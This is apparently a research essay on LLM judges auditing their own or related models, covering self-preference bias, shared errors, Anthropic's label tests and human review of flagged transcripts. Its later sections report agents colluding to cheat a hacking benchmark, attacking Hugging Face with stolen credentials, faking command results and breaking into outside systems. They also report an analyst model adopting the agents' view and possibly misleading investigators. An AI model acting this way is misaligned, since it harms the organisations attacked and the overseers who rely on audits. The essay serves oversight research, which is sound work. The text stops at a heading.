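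Most of the harmful actions were also staged. Models rarely do anything seriously harmful in ordinary use, so the researchers provoked them with planted comments and a threat of replacement. A model that leaks documents under that kind of pressure may rate the leak differently from one that leaks them unprompted.

The benchmark's tests provided an independent standard only for correctness, by showing which patches worked. In the other settings, the team measured leniency against the same judge's rating in a fresh context. A drop in the rating from 9 to 0 for leaking confidential documents is plainly a mistake, but a drop from 6 to 5 could make the rating more accurate.

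Even the 0.99 AUROC for correctness may not carry over to other code. The reader who asked about leniency in a fresh context also noticed that almost all the other judges scored GPT-5's patches lower than those of GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model, and wondered whether the judges' scores were very informative. This is a reason for caution, but it doesn't contradict the AUROC, because a judge could rank one model's patches well while comparing different models' patches badly.

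### Reviewing in a new conversation

Khullar and colleagues recommend copying the transcript and the action into a new conversation and asking for the rating there, which they consider a relatively easy way to avoid the failures they found. The main drawback is the extra computation. A follow-up question in the same conversation takes little computation because the server can reuse its earlier work, but in a new conversation it has to process the transcript again.

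Some coding tools already separate the review from the work. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) describes Kleene, a review tool that runs inside a developer's coding agent but starts its reviewers without the agent's conversation history. According to Anthropic's guide, a separate classifier model checks commands before they run in Claude Code's automatic mode. Anthropic also recommends that Claude show evidence, such as test output, so that a reviewer doesn't have to rely on Claude's claim that the work is done.

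Comment counts from GitHub, a code-sharing site, show no sign that review bots are easier on their own product's work. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) counted the comments that four bots left on pull requests, or proposed code changes. GitHub's Copilot averaged 2.35 comments on its own product's changes and 1.49 on other products'. Amazon Q averaged 8.08 and 4.94, and OpenAI's Codex averaged about 0.9 on both. But a bot can leave many comments and still miss a serious fault, and the two groups of changes may have differed in size or quality.

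Song found no significant overall advantage for a reviewer with a fresh context over a single review in the same session. The fresh reviewer caught 40% of the critical errors and the same-session reviewer caught 32%, which would fit a bias that mainly affects reviews of bad work, but Song did not test that difference. When Song also gave the fresh reviewer the request that had produced the work, it found 21.8% of all errors, compared with 27.1% when it saw only the finished work. Its overall score was also lower with the request, though not significantly.

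Song's result doesn't apply directly to Khullar and colleagues' advice, because they would give the reviewer the whole transcript. Someone auditing an agent's conduct needs the whole transcript, since the finished code may look fine even if the agent ignored an instruction or read a file it shouldn't have.

A fresh context also can't help a judge notice a fault it can't recognise. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) asked recent models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, to accept or reject finished code without knowing who had written it. The models were right 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

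That is far from an AUROC of 0.99, though the two measures aren't directly comparable. The difference may come from the kinds of faults in each study. Khullar and colleagues' models wrote each patch in one attempt, so obvious faults could remain. The agents in Cuadron and Gupta's study could run code and write their own tests, and they usually submitted work once those tests passed, so the remaining faults were mostly ones the tests had missed.

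Cuadron and Gupta also gave ten agents chains of 20 requests on the same software project. Each request came in a new conversation and built on the code the agent had left. The agents completed about half of the chains, and a request on broken code failed about twice as often as one on sound code. The agents repaired only 14% to 33% of failed tests, although nobody had asked them to look for earlier mistakes.

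When a message told the agents that their code had failed an outside check and gave them one chance to repair it, the share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%. The agents fixed between a tenth and a third of their mistakes with only that message, and between a quarter and a half when it also named the failing test.

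## Anthropic's test with transcripts labelled as Claude's

In Khullar and colleagues' experiments, telling a judge that it had written a patch barely changed its ratings. Anthropic runs a similar test on its own models, with transcripts of an agent's actions instead of patches. The company relies on Claude models to read other Claude models' transcripts and report what went wrong, so a judge that was more lenient towards transcripts labelled as Claude's would weaken its safety testing.

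### How much of the reading Claude does

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners only. The model's *System Card* (2026), a report on its abilities and safety tests, describes a large audit run by other models. An investigator model acts out a scenario with the model under test. It writes the user's messages, simulates tools and their results, and can rewind the conversation to try something else. A judge model then reads the record and scores it on several dozen measures. Anthropic ran 2,300 of these sessions for each model it tested. One measure, "self-serving bias", covers subtle favouritism towards the model itself or its developer, so a Claude model has to judge whether another Claude model favours Claude.

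Claude also reads training transcripts. For Mythos Preview, tools built on Claude Opus 4.6 summarised several hundred thousand of them and rated each summary for surprising or worrying behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes a Claude-based investigator that read transcripts monitoring had already flagged, alongside plain-language descriptions of the model's activations, and looked for places where the activations and the text disagreed. Claude grouped the findings, and people reviewed the groups.

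People do check this work, but they mostly check what Claude has flagged. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Mythos 5 reports that Mythos Preview graded 2,440 transcripts for signs that the newer model had refused or deliberately underperformed in tests of dangerous abilities. A researcher then read all nine transcripts that scored above 1 out of 10 for underperformance or above 3 for anything unusual or concerning. If the grader had scored a tenth too leniently, that transcript would have stayed among the 2,431 that nobody had to read. Excessive harshness is much easier to notice, because a researcher wastes time reading transcripts that should not have been flagged.

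### The test

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 described the test in February 2026, and the Mythos Preview card repeated it with more models. It works as follows:

1. A weaker model produces a set of synthetic transcripts of an agent at work. In some of them the agent does something unacceptable, such as giving itself more permissions or misleading the user.
2. The grader reads a transcript and scores how safely the agent behaved, from 0 to 10.
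3. The prompt tells the grader that the author was either Claude or another frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models available.
4. Anthropic compares the scores under the two labels.

The bias is the difference between the two averages:

bias = mean score when labelled as Claude's − mean score when labelled as another model's

The agent's conduct is the same under both labels, so a fair grader would score zero. A grader that gave 10 to everything labelled as Claude's and 0 to everything else would score 10. This directly tests the opening section's first condition for a fair audit, that the verdict does not depend on who wrote the text.

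Anthropic also varied whether a system prompt reminded the grader that it was Claude and whether the grader reasoned in writing before it gave a score. The four resulting combinations are probably the four variants that the Mythos Preview card mentions.

### Results by model

| Grader | Reported in | Favouritism towards the Claude label |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2026 | Measurable, especially with the reminder |
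| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | February 2026 | Measurable, especially with the reminder |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | February 2026 | Under 0.2 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Under 0.2 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | April 2026 | Noticeable in three of four variants, but less than in Haiku 4.5 |
| Mythos Preview, an earlier version | April 2026 | Under 0.1 points, not significantly different from zero |
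| Claude Opus 4.7 | June 2026 | Present |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | No significant bias |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | Clear, at 0.1 points |

In these results, a model's ability was a poor guide to its bias, as Yang and colleagues also found. Up to April, the bias appeared to fade as models improved. The smaller models had the most, the Opus models had little, and Mythos Preview had almost none. Opus 4.7 then showed the bias, Mythos 5 did not, and Mythos 5.1, the most capable model in the table, showed it again. A developer therefore has to repeat the test for each new grader. Anthropic has not always published a result, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, has no section on this bias.

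In the cards, Anthropic calls a bias of under 0.2 points in Opus 4.6 "very marginal" and a bias of 0.1 points in Mythos 5.1 "clear". The bias in Mythos 5.1 is not necessarily larger. "Clear" seems to mean that the measurement was precise enough to distinguish 0.1 from zero.

The numbers from different cards may not be strictly comparable either. According to the cards for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, only some of the transcripts contained an unacceptable act. The two later cards describe the transcripts simply as exhibiting unacceptable behaviour, though this may only be a change of wording. If the earlier sets did include many harmless transcripts, they could have reduced the measured bias, because a transcript that already scores close to 10 can't gain much from being labelled as Claude's. For example, if half the transcripts were harmless and always scored 10, an average bias of 0.2 points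 over the whole set would mean a bias of 0.4 points on the other half.

### How much a tenth of a point matters

A difference of 0.1 points on a ten-point scale is small, and Anthropic can ignore it for many purposes. If a grader gives every Claude transcript the same small bonus, the ranking of Claude models doesn't change. The bonus matters more in comparisons between companies. Anthropic uses Petri, its open-source auditing tool, to compare its models with other developers' models, and reports that Mythos 5 behaves better. If a Claude model judges such a comparison and can tell which company made each model, the bonus could contribute to the gap in scores, though 0.1 points would explain only a very small gap.

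The average is less reassuring about single transcripts. Over 100 transcripts, a bias of 0.1 adds up to 10 points. The grader could have produced that total by giving one extra point to each of ten transcripts, which would be a nuisance at most, or by scoring 99 transcripts identically and giving the last one, a serious breach, a 10 instead of a 0. Khullar and colleagues saw reversals of roughly that size in their email simulation. They were infrequent, but an audit is meant to catch infrequent events. For an auditor, the number of transcripts that moved from "unacceptable" to "acceptable" when the label changed would be more useful than the mean.

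The test also can't distinguish leniency towards Claude from harshness towards others, because it compares only the two labels. A third set of runs with no label would separate the two effects. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* found both when its judges scored selections of story ideas. Only the leniency is a problem when Claude audits Claude.

A Claude label might also raise scores because of Claude's reputation. A grader from any company might have read a lot about Anthropic's interest in safety and so give an ambiguous act by Claude the benefit of the doubt. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 favoured the Claude label more when the system prompt told them that they were Claude, which is some evidence against this explanation, since Claude's reputation was the same either way. But that reminder also mentioned the name a second time, which could have made the label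 more prominent. Giving the same labelled transcripts to a Gemini or GPT model would be a better check, since any preference it showed for the Claude label could not be self-preference.

### What the label leaves out

Anthropic designed this test so that the grader never sees its own work. The transcripts come from what the Mythos Preview card calls a "Haiku-class" model, which is not one of the graders. If a grader saw its own transcript, it might recognise it despite a false label, and the test would measure the effect of recognition as well as the effect of the label. The Mythos 5.1 card calls the result "self-recognition bias", which is a confusing name because the prompt names the author and the grader doesn't have to recognise anything.

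Haiku is Anthropic's line of small models, so the real author was probably a Claude model, like the graders. If the graders favor the way Claude models write or reason, that bias would raise their scores under both labels and cancel out when Anthropic subtracts one average from the other. The design therefore removes the kind of bias that Wataoka and colleagues attribute to familiar text.

Anthropic's stated worry is that Claude might, "intentionally or accidentally", collude with a model that it recognises as itself or as another Claude with the same quirks. The grader would have to recognise who wrote the transcript and then go easier on it. The test tells the grader that Claude wrote the transcript, which removes the first step, so it arguably overstates the danger. If a grader recognised Claude transcripts only half the time without being told, and favoured them by 0.1 points whenever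 it did, the average bias would be 0.05 points.

That argument works only if recognising its own writing affects a model in the same way as a label saying it wrote the text, which is doubtful for two reasons. Anthropic's graders were reviewing a record, so the test provides little evidence about a model that audits its work later in the same conversation, where Khullar and colleagues found the larger effect. A judge can also favour familiar text, or share its mistakes, without forming any view about who wrote it.

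The Mythos Preview card has the same gap. Opus 4.6 scored the new model on 15 dimensions of how well it kept to Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it wants Claude to behave. The card warns that a model may score well simply because it reasons about situations in the same way as its grader. It adds that the grader's biases probably don't have a large influence on the results, and refers the reader to the label test in the Opus 4.6 card. That test is decent evidence that the name "Claude" has little effect on Opus 4.6's judgments, but because it compares identical transcripts, it can't show whether Opus 4.6 overrates reasoning like its own.

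### Two Claude models as investigators

Anthropic has other evidence that does involve a model judging its own conduct. In earlier audits, Anthropic had always used a previous model as the investigator, partly to avoid having a model grade itself. But Mythos Preview was much better at investigating than its predecessors, drawing out more worrying behaviour in more realistic scenarios. Anthropic therefore ran the audit twice, once with a version of Opus 4.6 with reduced safeguards as both investigator and judge, and once with Mythos Preview in both roles, assessing itself along with the older models.

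The choice of investigator changed the specific findings but not the overall pattern of scores, and Anthropic saw no sign that either investigator favoured itself. There was no measure on which one investigator graded Mythos Preview significantly worse than an earlier model and the other graded it significantly better.

This is closer to a real self-audit than the label test is, and it rules out a large bias, but it would miss a moderate one. For example, Opus 4.6 might find Mythos Preview significantly worse than an older model on some measure, while Mythos Preview finds no significant difference. That could be favouritism, but it isn't a reversal in Anthropic's sense, because neither investigator rated Mythos Preview significantly better. The two runs also produced different conversations, so an investigator that provoked more bad behaviour could hide its own leniency in scoring it. Having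 both models score the same transcripts would remove that problem.

Both judges are also Claude models. If Claude models in general are lenient about some kind of misconduct, the two judges would agree and both be wrong. The Mythos 5.1 audit again used two investigator models for each scenario and averaged their scores, which evens out peculiarities of one investigator but not any they share.

### Assigned identities and company labels

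*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) reports much stronger effects from names. Anthropic changed who the judge thought the author was, whereas this study changed which model the judge thought it was itself. The researchers told some models their true identity and persuaded others that they were a competitor's model. The models preferred the identity they had been assigned, whether or not it was true.

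In the same work, models asked to pair words with names overwhelmingly paired the pleasant words with themselves and their own companies. That preference disappeared when the researchers used the API, where the models often could not identify themselves. This fits the effect of Anthropic's reminder. A name can only trigger self-preference if the model connects it with itself, and a grader running without a system prompt may not do so. The easiest precaution for a developer is therefore to leave both the grader's name and the author's name out of the grader's instructions.

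Hall and colleagues tested company labels in code review and got the opposite result. The coding agents did not favour their own company's code.

Much of the difference probably comes from how much evidence the judge has, as it may have for story ideas and code in the previous section. A judge deciding whether "wonderful" goes better with Claude or with ChatGPT has little to go on besides the names, while a reviewer can check whether code works. An agent's transcript falls in between, because it shows what the agent did but the judge still has to decide how bad it was.

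The form of the question also affects how large a bias appears. When a model has to choose between two names, even a tiny preference can decide every close case. Suppose a judge would score its own company's product 5.1 out of ten and a rival's 5.0. It would pick its own company's product every time if asked to choose, but its scores would show a bias of 0.1, the same as Mythos 5.1's. A preference of the same strength could therefore produce "extreme" self-preference in one experiment and a barely detectable bias in another.

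Loyalty to a company may also differ from leniency towards oneself. An agent can be indifferent to its developer's name and still overlook a fault in code it wrote, for the reasons that the label test does not cover.

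## Would a different model audit better?

Two Claude investigators might share blind spots. A model from another company could catch what they miss, but only if it makes different mistakes. Nearly all the experiments below tested finished answers, not chains of thought or records of an agent's work.

### Shared errors without favouritism

Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 20 wrong. Two checkers each answer the same questions, also getting 20 wrong, and approve the model's answer whenever it matches their own. One checker is unrelated to the model and its mistakes fall at random, so on average it approves 4 of the model's 20 wrong answers. The other is similar to the model and makes most of the same mistakes, so it approves 12.

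| | Unrelated checker | Similar checker |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers approved, of 20 | 4 | 12 |
| Right answers rejected, of 80 | 16 | 8 |
| Correct verdicts, of 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Approved answers that are right | 94% | 86% |

The two checkers would score the same on a test of overall accuracy, but the one more similar to the author misses three times as many errors, even though it doesn't favour the author. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, commenting on the news-summary experiment by Panickssery and colleagues, pointed out that the same thing would happen if a person answered a question and later marked their own answer.

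### Measuring how alike two models are

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a way to measure this overlap. Simply counting agreements doesn't work, because accurate models agree often just by being right. Two models with unrelated errors and 90% accuracy would agree on at least 81% of questions. Their measure, CAPA, therefore subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

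κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For multiple-choice questions, the two quantities are

observed = average over questions of Σ p₁(o) · p₂(o)

expected = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) × average of 1/(n − 1)

Here p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the probabilities that the two models give to option o, a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities they give to the correct option, and n is the number of options. A κ of 0 means the models agree no more than unrelated models of the same accuracy would, and a κ of 1 is the maximum.

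In the invented example, the expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The unrelated checker agrees with the author on 68 questions, so its κ is 0. The similar checker agrees on 84, so its κ is 0.16/0.32, or 0.5. An older measure, error consistency, counts any two wrong answers to a question as agreement. CAPA counts them only if they are the same, because a checker would approve a wrong answer that matches its own.

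Goel and colleagues then tested whether judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. They put 8,707 hard questions to 39 models, once with answer options and once without. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge. Nine judges then marked the free-form answers right or wrong without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, marked 71% of the answers by its small relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B. Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version, with 51% correct to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%.

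Across all nine judges, the average correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and its score was 0.84. Part of this correlation arises because more accurate models also resemble the judges more. With accuracy held constant, the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65, so similarity explained roughly an eighth to two fifths of the variation in scores that accuracy did not. The effect was generally stronger for smaller judges.

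Goel and colleagues call this "affinity bias", after recruiters' tendency to prefer candidates like themselves. The name suggests favouritism, but the experiment can't distinguish favouritism from shared error. Each judge could rely only on its own knowledge, so even an impartial judge would give extra marks to a model that made the same mistakes.

They also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared their mistakes on two benchmarks. Mistakes were more alike among the more accurate models, even though they compared only models from different developers. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that errors overlap more among accurate models, and among models that share a developer or a base architecture.

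Evidence from newer judges is mixed. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared the mistakes Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 made when checking agents' work against lists of requirements. On average, their errors overlapped by only 16.1% for research tasks and 20.6% for coding. These figures are not adjusted for chance. If overlap means the share of all errors that two judges have in common, two judges that each erred on a random fifth of cases would overlap by 11%. The judges also differed in strictness. A strict judge mostly errs by rejecting good work and a lenient one by approving bad work, so their errors would rarely coincide even if their knowledge were identical.

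*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that a different model would audit better. Its title describes the cheaper specialised judges it tested as "wrong in the same places" as language models, and the overlap persisted with each vendor's more expensive models. However, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels, so some of their shared errors may reflect unstated conventions or disagreements among the human raters rather than mistakes by the judges.

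### Bias towards relatives and students

An auditor from the same family may also score its relatives too generously. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, had nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Mistral answer 596 prompts and then score all 5,364 answers. Three trained people scored each answer as well. In simplified form, the team fitted this equation:

judge's score = judge's leniency + β × human score + γ × [own answer] + λ × [relative's answer]

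Each bracket is 1 if the description applies and 0 if it doesn't. γ is the bonus a judge gives its own answers over equally good ones from unrelated models, and λ is the bonus it gives answers from other models in its family. The GPT and Claude judges favored other models in their families, while the Llama and Mistral judges did not. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for instance, overrated even the older and weaker Claude v2.

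The bonuses were small. A judge's typical bonus for its own answers was about 0.02 points, on a scale where most averages lay between 0.9 and 1. But the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about the same size, so the bonus could change which ranked higher. The family effect remained when the team replaced the human scores with those of judges from other families. It could still reflect a preference for a certain style, because the equation assumes that judges and people like the same style.

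Models from different companies can still resemble each other, because developers train some models on text that another developer's model produced. One version of Llama-3.1-8B, for example, learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that model judges favour such students when the judge wrote the training text. The bias was greater for smaller students and hard to detect on subjective questions. Someone looking for an independent auditor would therefore need to know what the auditor and the transcript's author were trained on, as well as which companies made them.

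### Checking one's own answers, a relative's and a stranger's

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* compares all three arrangements, using models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families on nine benchmarks. Each model solved problems, then judged solutions by itself, its relatives and unrelated models, reasoning in writing before each verdict. The main measure is verifier gain:

gain = share of approved answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

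In the invented example, the gain is about 14 percentage points with the unrelated checker and 6 with the similar one. Accuracy would rise by about that much if a user kept asking the author for new answers until the checker approved one.

Gains were smallest when models checked their own solutions, larger when they checked solutions from other models in the same family, and largest when they checked solutions from other families. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to approve wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly less likely to approve wrong answers from other families. Even when the two models came from different families, the checker approved more wrong answers if their solutions were more alike.

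Another explanation, besides leniency, is that some models have already checked their work while solving the problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A model that missed an error on the first check is unlikely to find it on a second. This would make strong reasoning models poor auditors of their own answers even if they had no bias. Checking also helped more in Sudoku, logic and mathematics than in factual questions, where recognising a wrong answer takes about as much knowledge as giving the right one.

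*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models approve their own wrong answers. Six fairly small models answered questions about medical images and then judged their own answers in a fresh context, where they approved 71% of the wrong ones. The team then gave every model the same set of wrong answers from all six, without saying which model wrote which. After allowing for how permissive each judge was and how plausible each model's errors were, every model was more likely to accept its own wrong answers, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high as for the others'. With that difference, a judge that accepts half of other models' wrong answers would accept about 70% to 90% of its own.

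Shared error seems to explain much of this. Jin and colleagues hid the wrong answer, so the model had no answer of its own to favour, and had it solve the problem again. It gave the same or a compatible wrong answer 79% of the time.

A model can check its own work better if it gets new information or a narrower question. *VeriHarness* (2026) suggests showing the checker several competing answers, having it test one claim at a time, and sending it back to a source or calculation. In one test, after a model had approved an answer to a question about an image, Jin and colleagues had it answer again from scratch. They turned any disagreement between the two answers into a specific question about the image, which a new copy of the model answered without seeing either answer. This caught 23.9% of the wrongly approved answers but also rejected 12.1% of the rightly approved ones.

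*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviews of code and documents, using the same 150 planted errors as the fresh-context experiment. Two fresh reviews by Claude Opus 4.6, the model that had produced the work, together found 42.7% of the errors. One review by Claude and one by a different model found 56.7%, or about 21 more errors. But this was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from adding a stronger reviewer rather than from mixing models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a lightweight model, scored lower than Claude did when it reviewed the work in the original session.

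Song's test may understate the benefit of using a different model. The errors were planted, so Claude had no particular reason to share the misconceptions behind them, as it might with its own mistakes. The comparison is also less reliable because Song's records contain no raw output from any of Claude's reviews.

An outside model also has to be accurate enough on the task to audit well. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) compares the answering model's own uncertainty with a second model's uncertainty on reading the answer, as signs that the answer is wrong. For answers from OLMo-7B, which was right 39% of the time, OLMo's own uncertainty gave an AUROC of 0.77, while the uncertainty of Mistral-7B, which was right 66% of the time, gave 0.88. For answers from Qwen-7B, which was nearly as accurate as Mistral, Qwen's own uncertainty was the better sign, with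 an AUROC of 0.82 against 0.67 for the second model's.

### What an insider might know

That last result suggests that replacing the model that wrote the transcript with a different one can lose information. A model has what researchers call "privileged access" if it can draw on facts about its own workings that no outside observer could learn from its behaviour. Such a model might explain its own transcript better than a different model could.

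*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models can predict their own behaviour, such as the second character of their reply to a given prompt. Each model was trained on examples of its own behaviour, and a second model was trained on the first model's behaviour. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted itself more accurately than Llama predicted it, at 49.4% compared with 36.6%.

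The advantage disappeared on a task much closer to auditing, which was to predict whether Llama would give in if a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama scored 74.5% and GPT-4o scored 76.5%. Models also failed to predict features of their own long replies, such as the main character's name in a story they would write. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts itself by silently working out its reply, which is feasible for a word or two but not for a story. An auditor is in a different position, because the transcript already exists and any model can read it.

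In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained several models to describe what patterns in Llama-3.1-8B's activations respond to. Llama-3.1-8B's own descriptions scored 76 out of 100 for agreement with reference descriptions, compared with 70 for Qwen3-8B and 74 at best for the much larger Llama-3.1-70B. But two closely related models, Llama-3-8B and the assistant version of Llama-3.1-8B, both scored 77. The advantage therefore seems to come from being built alike, and models built alike are also more likely to approve each other's mistakes. The models in this study received the activations directly, which an auditor reading a transcript does not.

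Later results conflict. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own answers helped others predict their behaviour better than explanations by outside models did, even stronger ones. Some of that advantage may come from access to the reasoning trace, though models without reasoning showed it too. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how each would behave if a prompt changed, and each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites another negative result, in which models predicted the randomness setting of their own output no better than that of other models' output. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises the general objection that a model may predict itself better than another model does just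 because the two differ in training or built-in tendencies, without any inner access.

Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, notes that if the best monitor for a model has the same base model, it may also share that model's values and blind spots. Garg trained models to have different characters and had them score the same stories. A judge's character changed its scores, but judges favoured stories by their own character or family only slightly. Sharing a family with the author did not help a judge recognise the author's character.

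This is mildly reassuring about favouritism, but it weakens the case for using an insider as auditor, since being related to the author didn't help the judges understand it better. It also means that changing auditors can change the standard, because a model with a different character may judge more harshly or mildly without being more accurate. An auditor's character might matter less when it checks whether a program works, though, since judging stories is a matter of taste.

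### Panels and paraphrases

Where no human scores are available, Spiliopoulou and colleagues recommend a panel of judges from several families, though they did not test one. Suppose three judges each miss 20% of errors, and the panel rejects an answer when at least two object. If their mistakes are unrelated, the panel misses 10.4% of errors, or about 2 of the 20 in the opening example. If they all miss the same errors, the panel misses 4, as a single judge would. If their mistakes are unrelated, a panel that rejects an answer whenever any judge objects would miss less than 1% of errors. But if each judge also wrongly rejects 20% of right answers, this panel would reject nearly half of them.

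Real panels probably fall between these extremes. According to Song's summary of *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, when two models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same answer about 60% of the time. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found only small gains from passing cases between its two kinds of judge. Before paying for a panel, a developer could give its members known errors by the model under audit and count how many they all miss, which their average accuracy wouldn't show.

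Paraphrasing a text to hide its author could reduce a judge's preference for familiar wording, much as standardising the code did in *Style, Not Self*. But the paraphrasing model will add its own style, which a judge from the same model family may favour. In an agent's transcript, rewording could also remove evidence, such as the exact command that deleted a file.

A paraphrase also cannot remove a shared misconception, because a faithful paraphrase keeps the mistake. In Jin and colleagues' study, models usually repeated their errors even when the original answer was completely hidden, a more drastic change than any rewording.

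## Models reading the transcripts of real incidents

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each found that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. The records were too long for people to read in full, so investigators had models from the same companies do most of the reading. Unlike most of the experiments so far, these audits covered long records of agents at work, including their chains of thought.

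### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents taking a hacking benchmark found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and began working together to cheat the scoring. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to find out how the scoring worked.

OpenAI let two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigate at its offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that they analysed about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, in six days spread across three visits. They had access to the raw chain of thought, which outsiders normally don't get. They used GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis, and OpenAI provided roughly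 $400,000 of model time for free.

Sol was also one of the models under investigation. For the last visit, OpenAI searched for the agents that had used the main message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, 122 from Sol and 1,074 from an unreleased research model. (The total of about 1,300 includes some from earlier visits.) Sol was therefore auditing its own work in about a tenth of this set. OpenAI redacted details of how it trained the research model, so outsiders can't tell how closely the two models are related. The research model couldn't audit itself because OpenAI had deactivated it after the attack.

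The analysts worked in stages. Sol first read every transcript in pieces, looking for one kind of behaviour at a time, such as deceiving people or tampering with records. It listed the relevant entries, explained each one and rated its importance from 1 to 5. Other copies of Sol then read the top-rated entries and a random sample of the rest, and wrote up their conclusions. The team ran twelve of these searches on the full set of transcripts, and the analysts produced well over a thousand pages over the whole investigation.

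People checked only a small part of this by hand. They read many of the agents' messages and passages from many transcripts, but an analyst had usually chosen the passages. They also read some passages at random and some that OpenAI's researchers had pointed out. For several searches, including the last one on evading security checks, they had no time to go through much of the output.

### Taking the agent's point of view

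METR found that Sol "would often uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to private code at Hugging Face, and described the change as something harmless. METR considers Sol's write-up substantially misleading because it did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the team had another analyst look again, it suggested that the first one might have been too harsh. It pointed out that the agent had approval from the message board, meaning from the other agents, and added that the agent might have thought the code's owner approved too.

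METR saw no sign that either analyst was lying, and some of the analysts' other mistakes had nothing to do with leniency. One left a lot of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed that agents had faked the recorded results of some of their own commands. A later search for tampering found this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set, but still missed some cases. METR attributes those misses mostly to the complexity of the tampering. Sol did better when it had something specific to look for. For 93 of 100 random messages from the board, it found the exact step at which an agent had posted the message.

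Some of the audit's findings are therefore more reliable than others. If Sol reports that an agent faked a result, a person can look up the entry. Sol's finding that agents very rarely thought about hiding from people is much harder to check, because the only evidence for it is that Sol found so little. OpenAI's researchers had the same impression, and the company's own monitoring had turned up nothing notable by then. But an analyst biased in the agent's favor is most likely to go wrong on this kind of question.

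METR could not rule out that Sol had deliberately misled the team. During the incident, copies of Sol had knowingly joined other agents in forbidden activity, and METR worried that reading about this might make Sol more likely to collude while analysing it. METR noticed no lies but was not confident that it would have caught them. The investigation also cannot show whether another company's model would have been more sceptical, since Sol did nearly all of the analysis.

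METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors. It also thinks nobody could have done a similar investigation in six days without AI.

### Anthropic's search for incidents

OpenAI's disclosure of the attack led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) reports three incidents found in a review of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic had told Claude models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, and they broke into the systems of three organisations.

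The review missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. In a longer assessment in September, Anthropic explained that it had relied on an AI agent's search, which overlooked a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. The mistake seems to have been in choosing which transcripts to read rather than in judging them. Anthropic discovered the gap in August while collecting transcripts for METR, which has agreed to investigate the incidents independently.

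Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious.

Finding the same four incidents is only weak evidence that the scan works well. A scan that catches 80% of incidents has a 41% chance of finding all four (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), and one that catches only half still has about a 6% chance. The same outside company also built the tests behind all four incidents, so these incidents may resemble one another more than they resemble one nobody has found.

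### A monitor that believed the reasoning

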